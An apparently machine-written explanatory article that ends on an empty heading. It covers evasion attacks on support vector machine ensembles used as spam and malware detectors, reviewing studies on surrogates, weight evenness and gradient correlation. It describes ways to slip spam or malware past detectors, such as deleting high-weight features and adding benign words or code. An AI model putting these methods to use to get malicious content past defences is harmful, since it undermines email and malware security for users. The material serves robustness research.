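# Why ensembles of support vector machines can be easier to evade than a single one

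## What are support vector machine ensembles and evasion attacks?

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into one decision. Security engineers use both to catch spam, malicious software and network intrusions. In an evasion attack, someone who wants to get past the classifier rewrites a message or program until the classifier accepts it.

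Zhang, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Gradient Correlation*, found that an ensemble of SVMs can be easier to evade than one SVM when the attacker has to estimate the classifier from limited data. An ensemble can look safer because the attacker seems to have many classifiers to fool instead of one. In June 2026, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, proposed turning a single trained classifier into an ensemble as a defence, with a random few of its members deciding each input. Whether using more classifiers reduces security depends on what the attacker knows, how the members' outputs combine, and how one measures the attacker's effort.

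### The single machine

A classifier needs its inputs as numbers. Spam filters usually turn an email into a list of features, one per word in a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 if the word occurs and a 0 if it does not. Malware detectors do the same with the permissions an app requests or the functions it calls. In the Android malware benchmark behind *DeepTrust* (2025), each app becomes a vector of 1,461,078 zeros and ones, though most detectors keep only a few thousand of these features. This coding is crude, but *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that it remains a standard first line of defence against malware because it takes little computation. The paper still includes linear SVMs among the detectors it tests.

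A linear SVM gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. Its score for an input x is

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where w is the list of weights and b a constant. A score of zero or more means "malicious", a score below zero "legitimate". A positive weight therefore marks a feature as evidence of malice, and a negative weight marks it as evidence of innocence. The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin works in this way, as Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, observe: it runs several hundred yes-or-no tests on an email and compares a weighted sum of the answers with a threshold.

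The inputs with g(x) = 0 form a flat boundary between the two classes. Many flat boundaries may separate the same training examples, and the SVM algorithm picks the one that lies farthest from the nearest example. That distance is the margin. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the usual version of the algorithm, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set out in full, lets some examples violate the margin at a price. It minimizes

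½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training example and −1 for a legitimate one, and ξᵢ measures how far example i violates the margin. The margin is 1/‖w‖ wide, so small weights mean a wide margin. The regularization constant C sets how heavily violations are penalized. A smaller C widens the margin and allows more errors on the training data, so the boundary follows individual training examples less closely.

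Sometimes no flat boundary does the job. A kernel SVM replaces the product w·x with a measure of similarity between the input and the training examples. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel the score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

Each term is largest when x equals the training example xᵢ and shrinks with distance at a rate set by γ. Only examples on or inside the margin have a coefficient αᵢ above zero. An input close to malicious examples with a positive coefficient gets a high score, and the boundary can curve around those examples.

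What an attacker wants from either machine is its gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes. For a linear SVM the gradient is simply w, the same at every input. For an RBF SVM it is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ),

which is different at every x, so the attacker has to work it out again after each step. This is a small obstacle. In a tutorial for a software library, SecML's *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, an RBF classifier sorts points in a plane with 99% accuracy on 100 test points. An attack that follows the gradient then carries one of those points into another class after six gradient calculations. Good accuracy on untouched inputs is no evidence of security.

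### Building and combining the members

Running the same algorithm twice on the same data gives the same SVM, so the members of an ensemble have to be trained differently. Bagging trains each member on its own random sample, made by drawing N times from the N training examples and putting each example back after drawing it. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples and repeats some of the others. The random subspace method instead trains every member on all the examples but uses only a random subset of the features for each, perhaps half.

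*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, a 2024 paper on SVM ensembles, notes that two combination rules are common. Averaging uses the sign of the members' mean score, while voting uses the majority of their individual decisions. The two rules can disagree. If three members give an email the scores +5, −1 and −1, the mean is +1 and averaging blocks it, but voting lets it through by two to one.

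Averaging has a consequence that matters a good deal for security when the members are linear. With M members,

(1/M) Σ (wᵐ·x + bᵐ) = w̄·x + b̄,

where w̄ is the mean of the members' weight vectors and b̄ the mean of their constants. A feature that a member never saw counts as weight zero for that member. The whole ensemble is thus one linear classifier again, and Biggio and colleagues remarked in 2010 that it costs no more to run than a single one. An attacker who knows w̄ and b̄ can forget that the members exist.

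For example, a toy spam filter with five words might average two support vector machines that each use four of the words. The first has weights (5, 0, 2, 1, 1) and constant −5, and the second has weights (3, 2, 0, 1, 1) and constant −1. Their average has weights (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) and constant −3.

Averaging RBF SVMs gives a longer sum of RBF terms, whose gradient is the mean of the members' gradients, but no single weight vector describes the ensemble. A vote among linear SVMs is not linear either, because its boundary is made of pieces of the members' boundaries. The outcome of a vote also jumps from one class to the other, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. The attacker can follow the gradient of the averaged scores instead, but this is not guaranteed to give the shortest route across the boundary.

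### Evasion as a search for the smallest change

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as follows: given a malicious input x, find the x' that

minimizes d(x, x') subject to g(x') < 0.

The distance d represents the attacker's effort. When features are 0 or 1, d is usually the Hamming distance, which is the number of features that differ between x and x'. For spam, this is roughly the number of words the spammer has to change. Misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" changes that word's feature from 1 to 0, and adding a word typical of legitimate mail changes its feature from 0 to 1. The attack changes only the input, not the classifier.

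The hardness of evasion is the average of this smallest distance over all malicious inputs. *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, made it a design goal alongside accuracy.

To evade a linear classifier with binary features using the fewest changes, an attacker can sort the features by the absolute value of their weights, largest first, and go down the list. The attacker deletes each feature that is present and has a positive weight, adds each one that is absent and has a negative weight, and skips the rest, stopping once the score is below zero. Each change lowers the score by the absolute value of that feature's weight, whatever the other features are, so making the largest reductions first gives the fewest changes possible, provided that the attacker is free to make every change on the list.

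Take an email that contains all five words of the toy filter. Its score is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 5. Deleting the first word brings it down to 1. Deleting the second brings it to 0, which still counts as malicious, and deleting the third brings it to −1. Three deletions are enough, and no two would have been. Half of the filter's total weight sits on one word, which makes that word an obvious place to start. (Weight evenness, a score for how equally a classifier spreads its weights, captures this and carries much of the early case for ensembles.)

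The two members behind this average gave the original email scores of 4 and 6. After the three deletions, they give it −3 and +1. The second member alone would still have blocked the email, but the first member's low score outweighs it in the average, so the attacker did not have to get the email past both members.

A classifier can be made harder to evade just by making it flag more inputs. Raising b from −3 to −1 increases every email's score, so the same email now needs five deletions to get through, but the filter is also more likely to flag legitimate mail. Comparing how hard two classifiers are to evade therefore means little unless their false alarm rates are about the same.

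The greedy attack is only approximate for SVMs with an RBF kernel. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on feature selection, point out that gradient descent can end in a flat region where the input is still classified as malicious. They run one search from the malicious input and another from the nearest legitimate example, and keep the result closer to the original input.

### Changes that the attacker cannot make

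So far the attacker could delete any word, but deleting parts of malware can break it. Removing an embedded object from a PDF file tends to corrupt the file's structure, while inserting one is simple because the format allows anyone to append a new version of the document. So when Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors in 2014, they only allowed feature values to increase. Attackers on Android face a similar limit, since the code they want to remove may be the code that does the damage.

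An attacker who can only add words cannot evade the toy filter, because every weight is positive. If the vocabulary also includes three words typical of honest mail, with weights −3, −2 and −1, and the email contains none of them, adding all three lowers the score from 5 to 2, then to 0, then to −1, without removing any incriminating words. Herzog and colleagues attribute this weakness to adding up the weights, which lets enough innocent features cancel any amount of malicious evidence. They also describe a more realistic attack on Android detectors, which inserts slices of code from harmless apps into a malicious one. One inserted slice can switch on several features together, so the number of changed features only roughly measures the work involved.

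### What the attacker knows

The greedy attack needs the weights, which an attacker may not have. Biggio and colleagues (2014) divide what an attacker can know into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters, plus any feedback from submitting inputs and seeing how they are classified. An attacker who knows the target completely can mount a white-box attack. Few real attackers know that much, but the case is still worth testing because it shows the worst outcome to plan for. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives this reason in its guide to attacks on machine learning.

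A limited-knowledge attacker typically knows the features and the algorithm but not the weights, so the attacker trains a surrogate, a classifier that imitates the target. The training data may be a leaked part of the target's training set or similar emails from another source, with labels that the attacker gets from the target or supplies independently. The attacker then uses the surrogate to plan the changes and tries them on the real filter. If they work there too, the attack transfers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for an attack that succeeds against any different, possibly unknown, model.

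Sources use different labels for how much an attacker knows. NIST uses "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge and "gray-box" for anything between that and white-box, whereas the 2024 paper on diversified feature selection applies "black-box" to attackers who know part of the system. It is safer to go by what the attacker knows than by the label.

In the toy example, an attacker who knows the five words but deletes them in random order needs 3.6 deletions on average, instead of the three needed with full knowledge, and five at worst, when the heavy word comes last. Biggio and colleagues simulated partial knowledge similarly in 2010, by shuffling the order in which the attack goes through the features. A surrogate introduces different errors, which depend on its training data and on how consistently the algorithm learns similar weights from similar data. If the surrogate ranks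 the features as the target does, the attacker changes them in the same order as someone with full knowledge.

An input that only just passes the surrogate will often be caught by the target. Both Zhang and colleagues and the 2014 study therefore have the attacker keep lowering the surrogate's score as far as a fixed budget of changes allows. The natural measure is then the share of malicious inputs that the target still catches at each budget, which differs from the hardness of evasion.

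In the 2014 study, Biggio and colleagues tested this attack against single SVMs. They trained the detectors on 500 PDF files, using counts of about 100 keywords as features, and set them to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade the linear SVM almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords; the RBF SVM was somewhat harder to evade. The attacks succeeded only slightly less often when the attacker had to build a surrogate from just 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on. The surrogate was trained on labels assigned by the target, but the true labels gave similar results, so an attacker who could not query the detector would have done nearly as well.

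## Why were ensembles expected to be harder to evade?

Security engineers trusted ensembles for two reasons. The first is that fooling several classifiers seems to take more work than fooling one. The second applies only to linear classifiers. Averaging them tends to spread the weight over more features, so an attacker has to change more features to evade the ensemble. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, and researchers had tested neither much before 2009.

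### Several classifiers to fool

In *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection* (2006), Perdisci, Gu and Lee described an early security system that relied on the argument from numbers. They wrote that evading several models at the same time is "intuitively harder than evading just one model". Their system looks for attacks in the data that network packets carry, called the payload. Its ensemble consists of one-class SVMs, which learn from normal traffic alone and flag whatever differs too much from it.

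Each of the 11 members counts how often pairs of byte values occur in the payload at a different spacing. One member counts pairs of adjacent bytes, the next counts pairs with one byte between them, and so on up to a gap of ten. A payload passes if most members accept it, so an attacker would have to make malicious code look normal for most of these spacings at once.

Perdisci and colleagues trained the system on one day of requests to a university department's web server and measured false alarms on four more days, about 1.3 million packets. It detected all 18 attacks they tested while flagging fewer than 0.5% of the normal packets. The hardest to detect was a "polymorphic blending attack", which re-encodes malicious code so that its byte pairs occur about as often as they do in normal traffic. Their version of PAYL, an existing detector that looks at adjacent bytes, missed this attack even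 at a false alarm rate of 11%.

The blending attack was designed to evade PAYL, not the ensemble, so this result does not show how well the ensemble would resist an attack designed for it. Perdisci and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such an attack would have to imitate the frequencies of seven-byte sequences, but they did not try one. One of the single classifiers, a simple distance-based model using adjacent bytes, also did better than the ensemble, catching all 18 attacks with false alarms on only about 0.1% of packets. They still preferred the ensemble because they expected attackers to adapt the blending attack to any single classifier. They may have been right, but this is the original intuition again, and the experiment does not test it.

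Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, complained that the case for ensembles was only intuitive and qualitative, and tried to support it more rigorously. In one experiment, they treated the tests in the spam filter SpamAssassin as small classifiers and added them in batches, from 119 to 619. An attacker with full knowledge gained less and less from modifying spam as the number of tests grew. However, their model measured the attacker's effort as the total change in the tests' scores, so a new test that raises the score of spam makes evasion harder by definition, even if a spammer could fool that test with one keystroke.

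Their other experiment is more informative because it counted changed features. They compared one linear SVM that used all the SpamAssassin tests with ensembles of 3 and 11 members, each using a separate share of the tests. One member was SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier. The ensemble blocked an email if any member flagged it. When an attacker with full knowledge could switch off one test per email, the single SVM missed about 70% of the spam and the ensembles missed between 35% and 45%.

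The single SVM did better on unmodified mail, with fewer false alarms and less missed spam. The ensembles were two to three times worse by an error measure that counted a false alarm as a hundred times as bad as a missed spam.

The argument from numbers applies literally when a filter blocks an email that any member flags, because the attacker then has to fool every member. In the toy filter, the second member gives the email with all five words a score of 6, which falls below zero only if the attacker deletes all four of the words that member uses. Fooling both members therefore takes four deletions, while fooling their average takes three. Blocking on any single flag also causes more false alarms. An honest email that contains only the second and fourth words scores −1 on average and gets through under averaging, but the second member gives it +2, which is enough to block it under the stricter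 rule. With averaging or voting, the attacker can leave some members unfooled, so the argument is weaker.

In 2010, Biggio, Fumera and Roli noted that several authors had claimed ensembles were more robust because an attacker must evade more than one classifier. They found no clear theory or experiment behind the claim and pointed to some evidence against it. Some biometric systems check several traits, but an impostor can get past them by faking only one.

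Even so, the belief has lasted in a more careful form. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, still recommends ensembles. It specifies that the members should differ sufficiently, for instance in their features, training or type of model, and that they should be combined so that an input that evades one member can't control the result. Both conditions matter. For example, eleven copies of the same SVM would be no harder to evade than one, although the simple argument from numbers would apply to them.

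### Spreading the weight

The toy filter would be harder to evade if it relied less on the word with the most weight, even without adding classifiers. Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already warned against giving any single feature too much weight, and they changed how the SVM is trained to prepare it for an attacker who deletes features.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, suggested getting a similar effect by averaging classifiers trained on subsets of the features. Their method is nearly the random subspace method under another name. The reasoning is that when a few features separate spam from honest mail very well, a learning algorithm gives them most of the weight and gives little to weaker features that carry the same information. Some members of the ensemble lack the strong features, so they rely on the weaker ones. Averaging then reduces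 the weight on the strong features, because those members contribute zero for them, and increases the weight on the weaker features.

In 2010 Biggio and his co-authors extended the idea to bagging. A word that looks decisive in the full training set may look less so in a random sample that leaves out some of the emails that made it look decisive. They could not derive the effect mathematically and offered this only as an intuition. The intuition is also weaker for bagging, since each classifier in the ensemble can still use every feature.

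Kolcz and Teo measured how concentrated the weights are by sorting them by absolute value, largest first, and computing

F(k) = (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

F(k) is the share of the total weight carried by the k heaviest features. If all n weights are equal, F(k) is k/n. If one feature has all the weight, F(k) is 1 for every k of at least 1.

The curve bears directly on evasion. Let W be the sum of the absolute weights. Changing k binary features can lower the score by at most W·F(k), so an attacker needs at least the smallest k for which

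F(k) > g(x)/W.

For the email with all five words and weights (4, 1, 1, 1, 1), g(x) is 5 and W is 8, so F(k) has to exceed 0.625. The values of F are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. The third is the first above 0.625, so the attacker needs three deletions, as before. If the same total weight is spread evenly, with 1.6 on each word and the constant still at −3, the values become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the attacker needs four deletions.

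The 2010 study condensed the whole curve into a single number, the weight evenness:

E = 2/(n − 1) · [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))].

E is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all the weights are equal. For the toy filter, the values of F add up to 3.75, so E = (2/4)(5 − 3.75) = 0.625. (This equals g(x)/W only by coincidence.) The two members have evenness of only about 0.39 and 0.5, so averaging made the weights more even, as Kolcz and Teo expected.

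However, evenness is only a rough guide to the number of changes. The four filters below all have a total weight of 8 and a constant of −3, and each gives the five-word email a score of 5.

| Weights | Evenness E | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 | 3 |
| 2.6, 2.6, 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.675 | 2 |
| 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1 | 4 |

The third filter is more even than the second but easier to evade. E measures the whole curve, but the attacker only needs the curve to reach g(x)/W, and deleting two fairly heavy words from the third filter's list is enough for that. E also ignores the constant b. The second member of the toy ensemble is less even than the average but takes four deletions to evade, compared with three for the average, because its constant of −1 makes it flag everything more readily.

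A filter with perfectly equal weights may also be less accurate, because some words are better evidence of spam than others and equal weights don't reflect that.

### The spam experiments of 2010

Biggio, Fumera and Roli checked whether bagging and the random subspace method produce more even weights, and whether more even weights make a classifier harder to evade. They used the TREC 2007 collection of 75,419 real emails, about two thirds of them spam. They trained on the first 20,000 emails and tested on the next 20,000, with 20,000 words as features.

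They trained linear SVMs and, for comparison, logistic regression, which also learns a weighted sum. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members. In the random subspace method, each member got 30%, 50% or 80% of the words. In bagging, each member got a sample 30%, 50% or 100% as large as the training set. They repeated everything five times because both ways of building an ensemble depend on chance.

The main attack was the greedy one with full knowledge of the weights, which the study calls the worst case. The attacker could delete or add any word, up to a fixed number of changes per email. The study measured how much spam the filter still caught at each limit, rather than how many changes each spam needed to pass. This was averaged over all false alarm rates from 0 to 10% and scaled so that 0.1 is perfect. Averaging keeps a filter from looking secure simply because it flags more mail.

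Without an attack, the classifiers performed almost equally well. The single SVM scored 0.0993 and the SVM ensembles scored between 0.0992 and 0.0997, so more even weights did not noticeably reduce accuracy on this task. Under the worst-case attack, the two ways of building an ensemble performed differently. The table shows the SVM results and those of a separate experiment on SpamAssassin.

| Classifier | Evenness, word features | Worst-case attack, word features | Evenness, SpamAssassin | Worst-case attack, SpamAssassin |
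|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 0.233 | baseline | 0.147 | baseline |
| Bagging | 0.252 to 0.274 | always more robust | 0.126 to 0.162 | about the same |
| Random subspace | 0.192 to 0.251 | never more robust | 0.177 to 0.434 | almost always more robust |

On the word features, bagging made both the SVM and logistic regression more robust in every setting. The random subspace method helped logistic regression slightly, except when the ensemble had only five members. It never helped the SVM, although it produced more even weights than the single SVM in five of the nine settings.

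The study treats this as the one exception to an otherwise clear link between evenness and robustness, which seems a little generous. The random subspace method's most even SVM ensemble had an evenness (E) of 0.251, practically the same as the 0.252 of two bagged ensembles that did resist the attack better, so something other than E must have made the difference. The study does not explain it, but the toy table suggests one possible reason. E adds up the curve over all 20,000 words, while a well-informed attacker does most of the damage with the heaviest few. For logistic regression, changing fewer than 20 words was enough to bring the score down from above 0.099 to 0.08. An ensemble could raise E by evening out thousands of light weights and still leave the heaviest words about as heavy as before.

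In the SpamAssassin experiment, the features were 549 of the filter's own tests instead of words. The first 10,000 emails were used to train SpamAssassin's text classifier, the next 20,000 to train the linear classifiers that weigh the tests, and another 20,000 for evaluation. Bagging achieved little, but the random subspace method, with 20 members and 30% of the tests each, raised the SVM's evenness from 0.147 to 0.434.

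The likely reason is that nine of the tests are based on the text classifier's output, and these nine are far more informative than the rest. Bagged members always have all nine, so the learning algorithm gives them large weights. Many random subspace members have only a few, so the algorithm has to put more weight on other tests. This is the situation that Kolcz and Teo had in mind. The word features fit it less well because their weights were more even to begin with. This time the random subspace method slightly lowered the SVM's score without an attack, from 0.0983 for a single SVM to between 0.0952 and 0.0982 for the ensembles.

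Which method helps seems to depend on how much a few features dominate the single classifier, so neither is better in general.

### Even weights without an ensemble

SpamAssassin's developers adjust its default weights by hand because they do not trust learned weights to hold up against spammers. These weights had an evenness of 0.601, higher than that of any ensemble in the study, and were much more robust to the worst-case attack than a single SVM. Random subspace ensembles matched their robustness only when the attacker could make many changes. Without an attack, however, the default weights scored 0.0974, below the single SVM.

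A training algorithm can also make the weights more even. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, limited the size of each weight while training a linear SVM to detect Android malware. The resulting classifier's weights were more even than those of an SVM ensemble they trained for comparison. It outperformed the established classifiers they compared it with, including some designed for security, and its detection without an attack was only slightly worse. According to *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks*, choosing the right regularizer, the part of the training objective that limits the weights, can make a linear classifier much more secure, but the right choice depends on the kind of attack.

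If evenly distributed weights protect a linear classifier, an ensemble is one way to get them, but apparently not the best one. Adding members does not help in itself, because the average of these linear classifiers is a single linear classifier.

### Attackers who know less

Most spammers do not have the filter's weights, so the 2010 study also tried two weaker attacks that randomly reorder the true ranking of the features by weight. One swaps randomly chosen pairs, as many as half the number of features, and the other shuffles the whole ranking. The study reports results for these attacks only for ensembles of ten members, trained on half of the features or on samples half the size of the training set.

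Attackers with less accurate knowledge had to change many more words. Against logistic regression, a fully informed attacker needed to change fewer than 20 words. To do the same damage, the attacker with the partly spoiled ranking needed to change more than 60, and the one with the random ranking more than 400. Ensembles helped less consistently. On word features, bagging helped the SVM against both attacks, while the random subspace method helped it only against the random-ranking attack. On SpamAssassin, only the random subspace method with SVMs gave a clear improvement.

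One result contradicts the argument that more even weights make a classifier harder to evade. When the attacker ranked the tests completely at random, the single SVM was harder to evade than SpamAssassin with its default weights, even though the SVM's weights were far less even. This makes some sense, because even weights protect against an attacker who knows which tests carry the most weight. If a few tests carry most of the weight, an attacker who picks at random may take a long time to find them.

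Neither of the weaker attacks uses a surrogate. The researchers spoiled the ranking in the same way for one SVM and for an average of ten, as if both were equally hard to estimate. We therefore can't tell from these attacks whether a surrogate's errors are larger or smaller for an ensemble than for a single SVM.

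## What happened when attackers had to estimate the classifier?

The 2010 spam experiments simulated an ill-informed attacker by shuffling the correct ranking of the features. In the 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker instead trained a surrogate classifier and took the ranking from it.

On spam, the ensembles were easier to evade than a single support vector machine when the attacker had less than about 30% of the training emails, and harder when the attacker had more. When the attacker had only similar emails, the ensembles were always easier to evade. On malicious PDF files, the differences were small.

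### How the experiment worked

The targets were single SVMs and ensembles of SVMs, with either linear or RBF kernels. Each ensemble had 100 members, and each member used a random half of the features, an approach called the random subspace method. The ensembles combined their members' outputs by either averaging or voting. The study did not test bagging because earlier work had found the random subspace method more effective.

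The emails came from the PU3 collection. ACL Wiki's *Spam filtering datasets* describes the PU collections as encrypted messages from real users. A number replaces each word, which hides the text but still shows which words occur together. Zhang and colleagues extracted more than 30,000 words and kept the 200 with the highest information gain, meaning the words whose presence or absence reveals most about whether an email is spam. Of the 4,130 emails they used, 1,377 trained the target classifier, the attacker could use another 1,377 as similar data, and the remaining 1,376 were the test set.

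The malware task used about 1,000 PDF files and 114 keywords, with 333 files for training the target. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. The files came from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), which counted how often each keyword occurs, up to a limit of 100. Its attack on a linear SVM raised the count of the keyword with the most useful weight, usually "/Linearized", to the limit, then moved on to the next. The 2018 study recorded only whether a keyword is present, so each keyword could help the attacker only once.

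The attacker always knew the features and the learning algorithm. In one scenario, the attacker also had a random sample of 10% to 100% of the target's training data. In the other, the attacker had none of that data but could use 10% to 100% of the similar data.

After training a surrogate, the attacker ran the greedy attack using the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. The study measured the hardness of evasion, which is apparently the average number of changes made before the target accepts the input. This assumes that the attacker can tell when to stop, for instance by sending the email and checking whether it arrives. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times and averaged the results.

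An attacker who has all the training data can reproduce a single SVM exactly. With the same data, the attacker can build only a close approximation of an ensemble, because they don't know which features each member used and have to draw new random subsets.

### The results on email and PDF files

The break-even point was about 30%, or roughly 410 emails. Below that, attackers needed fewer changes to evade both the linear and the RBF ensembles than to evade the single SVMs.

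Few attackers can get part of a filter's training set, but collecting similar emails is much easier, so the second scenario is more realistic. In that scenario, the ensembles did worse than single SVMs no matter how many emails the attacker had. Having more emails made little difference against either kind of target. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two sources of data, but both came from PU3, so the differences were probably modest. A more important reason may be that a target's weights depend partly on chance patterns in its own training emails, which an attacker can't learn from other emails.

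On the PDF files, single SVMs and ensembles were about equally hard to evade, though attackers who knew less still tended to need slightly fewer added keywords to evade the ensembles. Averaging and voting gave much the same results on both tasks.

A later paper with the same lead author, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, repeated these tests and added a third task, telling handwritten 2s from 6s. It also gives the hardness of evasion for an attacker with full knowledge:

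| Task and kernel | Single SVM | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Email, linear | 4.08 | 5.21 |
| Email, RBF | 4.33 | 5.31 |
| PDF, linear | 5.61 | 6.48 |
| PDF, RBF | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Digits, linear | 10.44 | 11.17 |
| Digits, RBF | 21.48 | 18.76 |

An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier had to change about 28% more words to evade the linear email ensemble than to evade the single linear SVM. The ensemble lost this advantage as the attacker's data got worse. The RBF digit classifiers were an exception, because their ensemble was easier to evade even when the attacker had full knowledge.

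The email figures also differ from the 2010 results, in which the random subspace method never made an SVM on word features more robust. The 2010 study used 20,000 words instead of 200 and at most 20 ensemble members instead of 100, and it compared classifiers over the same range of false alarm rates. Any of these could explain the discrepancy.

Someone choosing a spam filter by accuracy would have picked the ensemble. In the 2024 paper, the linear ensemble classified 95.7% of emails correctly, compared with 94.4% for the single linear SVM. The gap was similar for RBF kernels.

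### Measuring how well the surrogate ranks the features

Zhang and colleagues introduced gradient correlation to explain the results. It compares the surrogate's ranking of the features with the target's. Despite its name, it is not a correlation coefficient.

Sort the absolute values of the target's gradient, largest first, and call them g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. Then put the same values in the order in which the surrogate ranks the features, and call them g′₁, g′₂, …, g′ₙ. For the first k features, the ratio is

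C(k) = (g′₁ + … + g′ₖ) / (g₁ + … + gₖ),

and the gradient correlation is the average of these ratios:

GC = (C(1) + C(2) + … + C(n)) / n.

If an attacker follows the surrogate to make k changes, C(k) is the share of the best possible reduction in the target's score that the attacker achieves. This is exact for a linear target if all the changes are possible and the surrogate is right about which features to add and which to delete.

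Suppose the target's gradient has the absolute values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the surrogate ranks the second feature first, then the first, the fourth and the third. In the surrogate's order, the values are 3, 4, 1 and 2, and their running totals are 3, 7, 8 and 10. In the best order, the running totals are 4, 7, 9 and 10. Dividing the surrogate's totals by the best totals gives 0.75, 1, 0.89 and 1. The gradient correlation is the average of these ratios, about 0.91.

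The study found higher gradient correlation for the ensembles than for the single SVMs on both email and PDF files. On email, an attacker needed less than half of the training data to build a surrogate that closely matched an ensemble, but more than 80% to do the same for a single SVM.

Zhang and colleagues write that the ensembles' scores were always higher, but this cannot be quite true when the attacker has all the training data. A single SVM retrained on that data with the same settings is an exact copy, so its gradient correlation is 1, and an ensemble can at best equal that.

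### What a high score does and does not mean

The study gives the range of gradient correlation as 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but a very bad ranking usually scores well above 0. In the example with values 4, 3, 2 and 1, ranking the features in reverse order scores 0.59, and ranking them at random scores 0.79 on average. The last ratio is always 1 if the surrogate ranks all of the target's features, because both totals then contain the same values. The procedure in the 2024 paper assigns zero to features that the surrogate or the target lacks, so a score of 0 is possible only if the surrogate has no feature that carries weight in the target.

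A bigger problem for comparing ensembles with single SVMs is that the score also depends on how even the target's weights are. If they are all equal, even a random ranking scores 1. If the target's values are 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, which have the same total as before but are more even, a random ranking scores 0.92 on average, slightly more than the 0.91 of the fairly good surrogate above. Ensembles made with the random subspace method often have more even weights than a single SVM, so part of their higher gradient correlation may come from this rather than from more accurate surrogates.

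The gradient correlation also ignores signs. A surrogate might rank a word highly but count it as evidence that an email is legitimate, when the target counts it as evidence of spam. Adding that word would make the target more likely to classify the email as spam, yet it would raise the correlation as much as a correct choice.

The 2024 paper describes two other problems with the original measure. It works only for binary features, and it averages over all the features although an attack changes only some of them. With 200 words and about five changes, the ratios that matter to a well-informed attacker make up only about 2.5% of the average. The updated version uses a single ratio, C(l), where l is the number of changes needed to evade the target. In the paper's example, the surrogate's first three choices are worth 3, 1 and 2 to the attacker, while the best three are worth 4, 3 and 2, so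 the score after three changes is 6/9, or about 0.67. This version is closer to what the attacker experiences, though it still ignores signs and favours even weights.

### Why the ensemble could be easier to copy but harder to evade

On email, the ensembles were harder to evade than single SVMs once the attacker had more than about 30% of the training data. Gradient correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how easy evasion is. If it did, the ensembles would have been easier to evade at nearly every level of exposure.

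The missing factor is how many changes the target would take to evade even with a perfect ranking. For a linear classifier, this depends on F(k), the share of the total weight W that the k heaviest features carry. When a surrogate supplies the ranking, the attacker needs the smallest k for which

C(k) · F(k) > g(x)/W,

again assuming that all the changes are possible and the surrogate has the signs right. With full knowledge, C(k) is 1 and the condition is the same as before. More even weights make F(k) smaller, which helps the defender, but they also tend to make C(k) larger, which helps the attacker.

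Two of the five-word toy filters show both effects. One has weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has a weight of 1.6 on every word. Both give the email a score of 5. The table shows what happens as the attacker's surrogate ranks the first filter's heavy word less accurately. Against the even filter, the gradient correlation is always 1 and the attacker always needs four deletions, however the surrogate ranks the words.

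| Place of the heavy word in the surrogate's ranking | Gradient correlation, uneven filter | Deletions, uneven filter | Deletions, even filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 1.00 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 0.85 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 0.73 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0.63 | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth | 0.54 | 5 | 4 |

In the second and third rows, the even filter has the higher gradient correlation and is still harder to evade. The uneven filter is harder to evade only in the last row, where the surrogate's mistakes hinder the attacker enough to reverse the order. The email results follow the same pattern, with the ensemble in place of the even filter. The toy example shows how the crossover can happen but doesn't prove that this is the whole cause, because real ensembles are only somewhat more even than single SVMs, and averaging may also make ensembles easier to estimate.

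The 30% threshold therefore varies from task to task, because it depends on how much more evenly the ensemble spreads its weights and how quickly the surrogate improves with more data. On the PDF files, the ensembles had only a small advantage against a fully informed attacker, so it is unsurprising that the results stayed close.

### How far the result can be trusted

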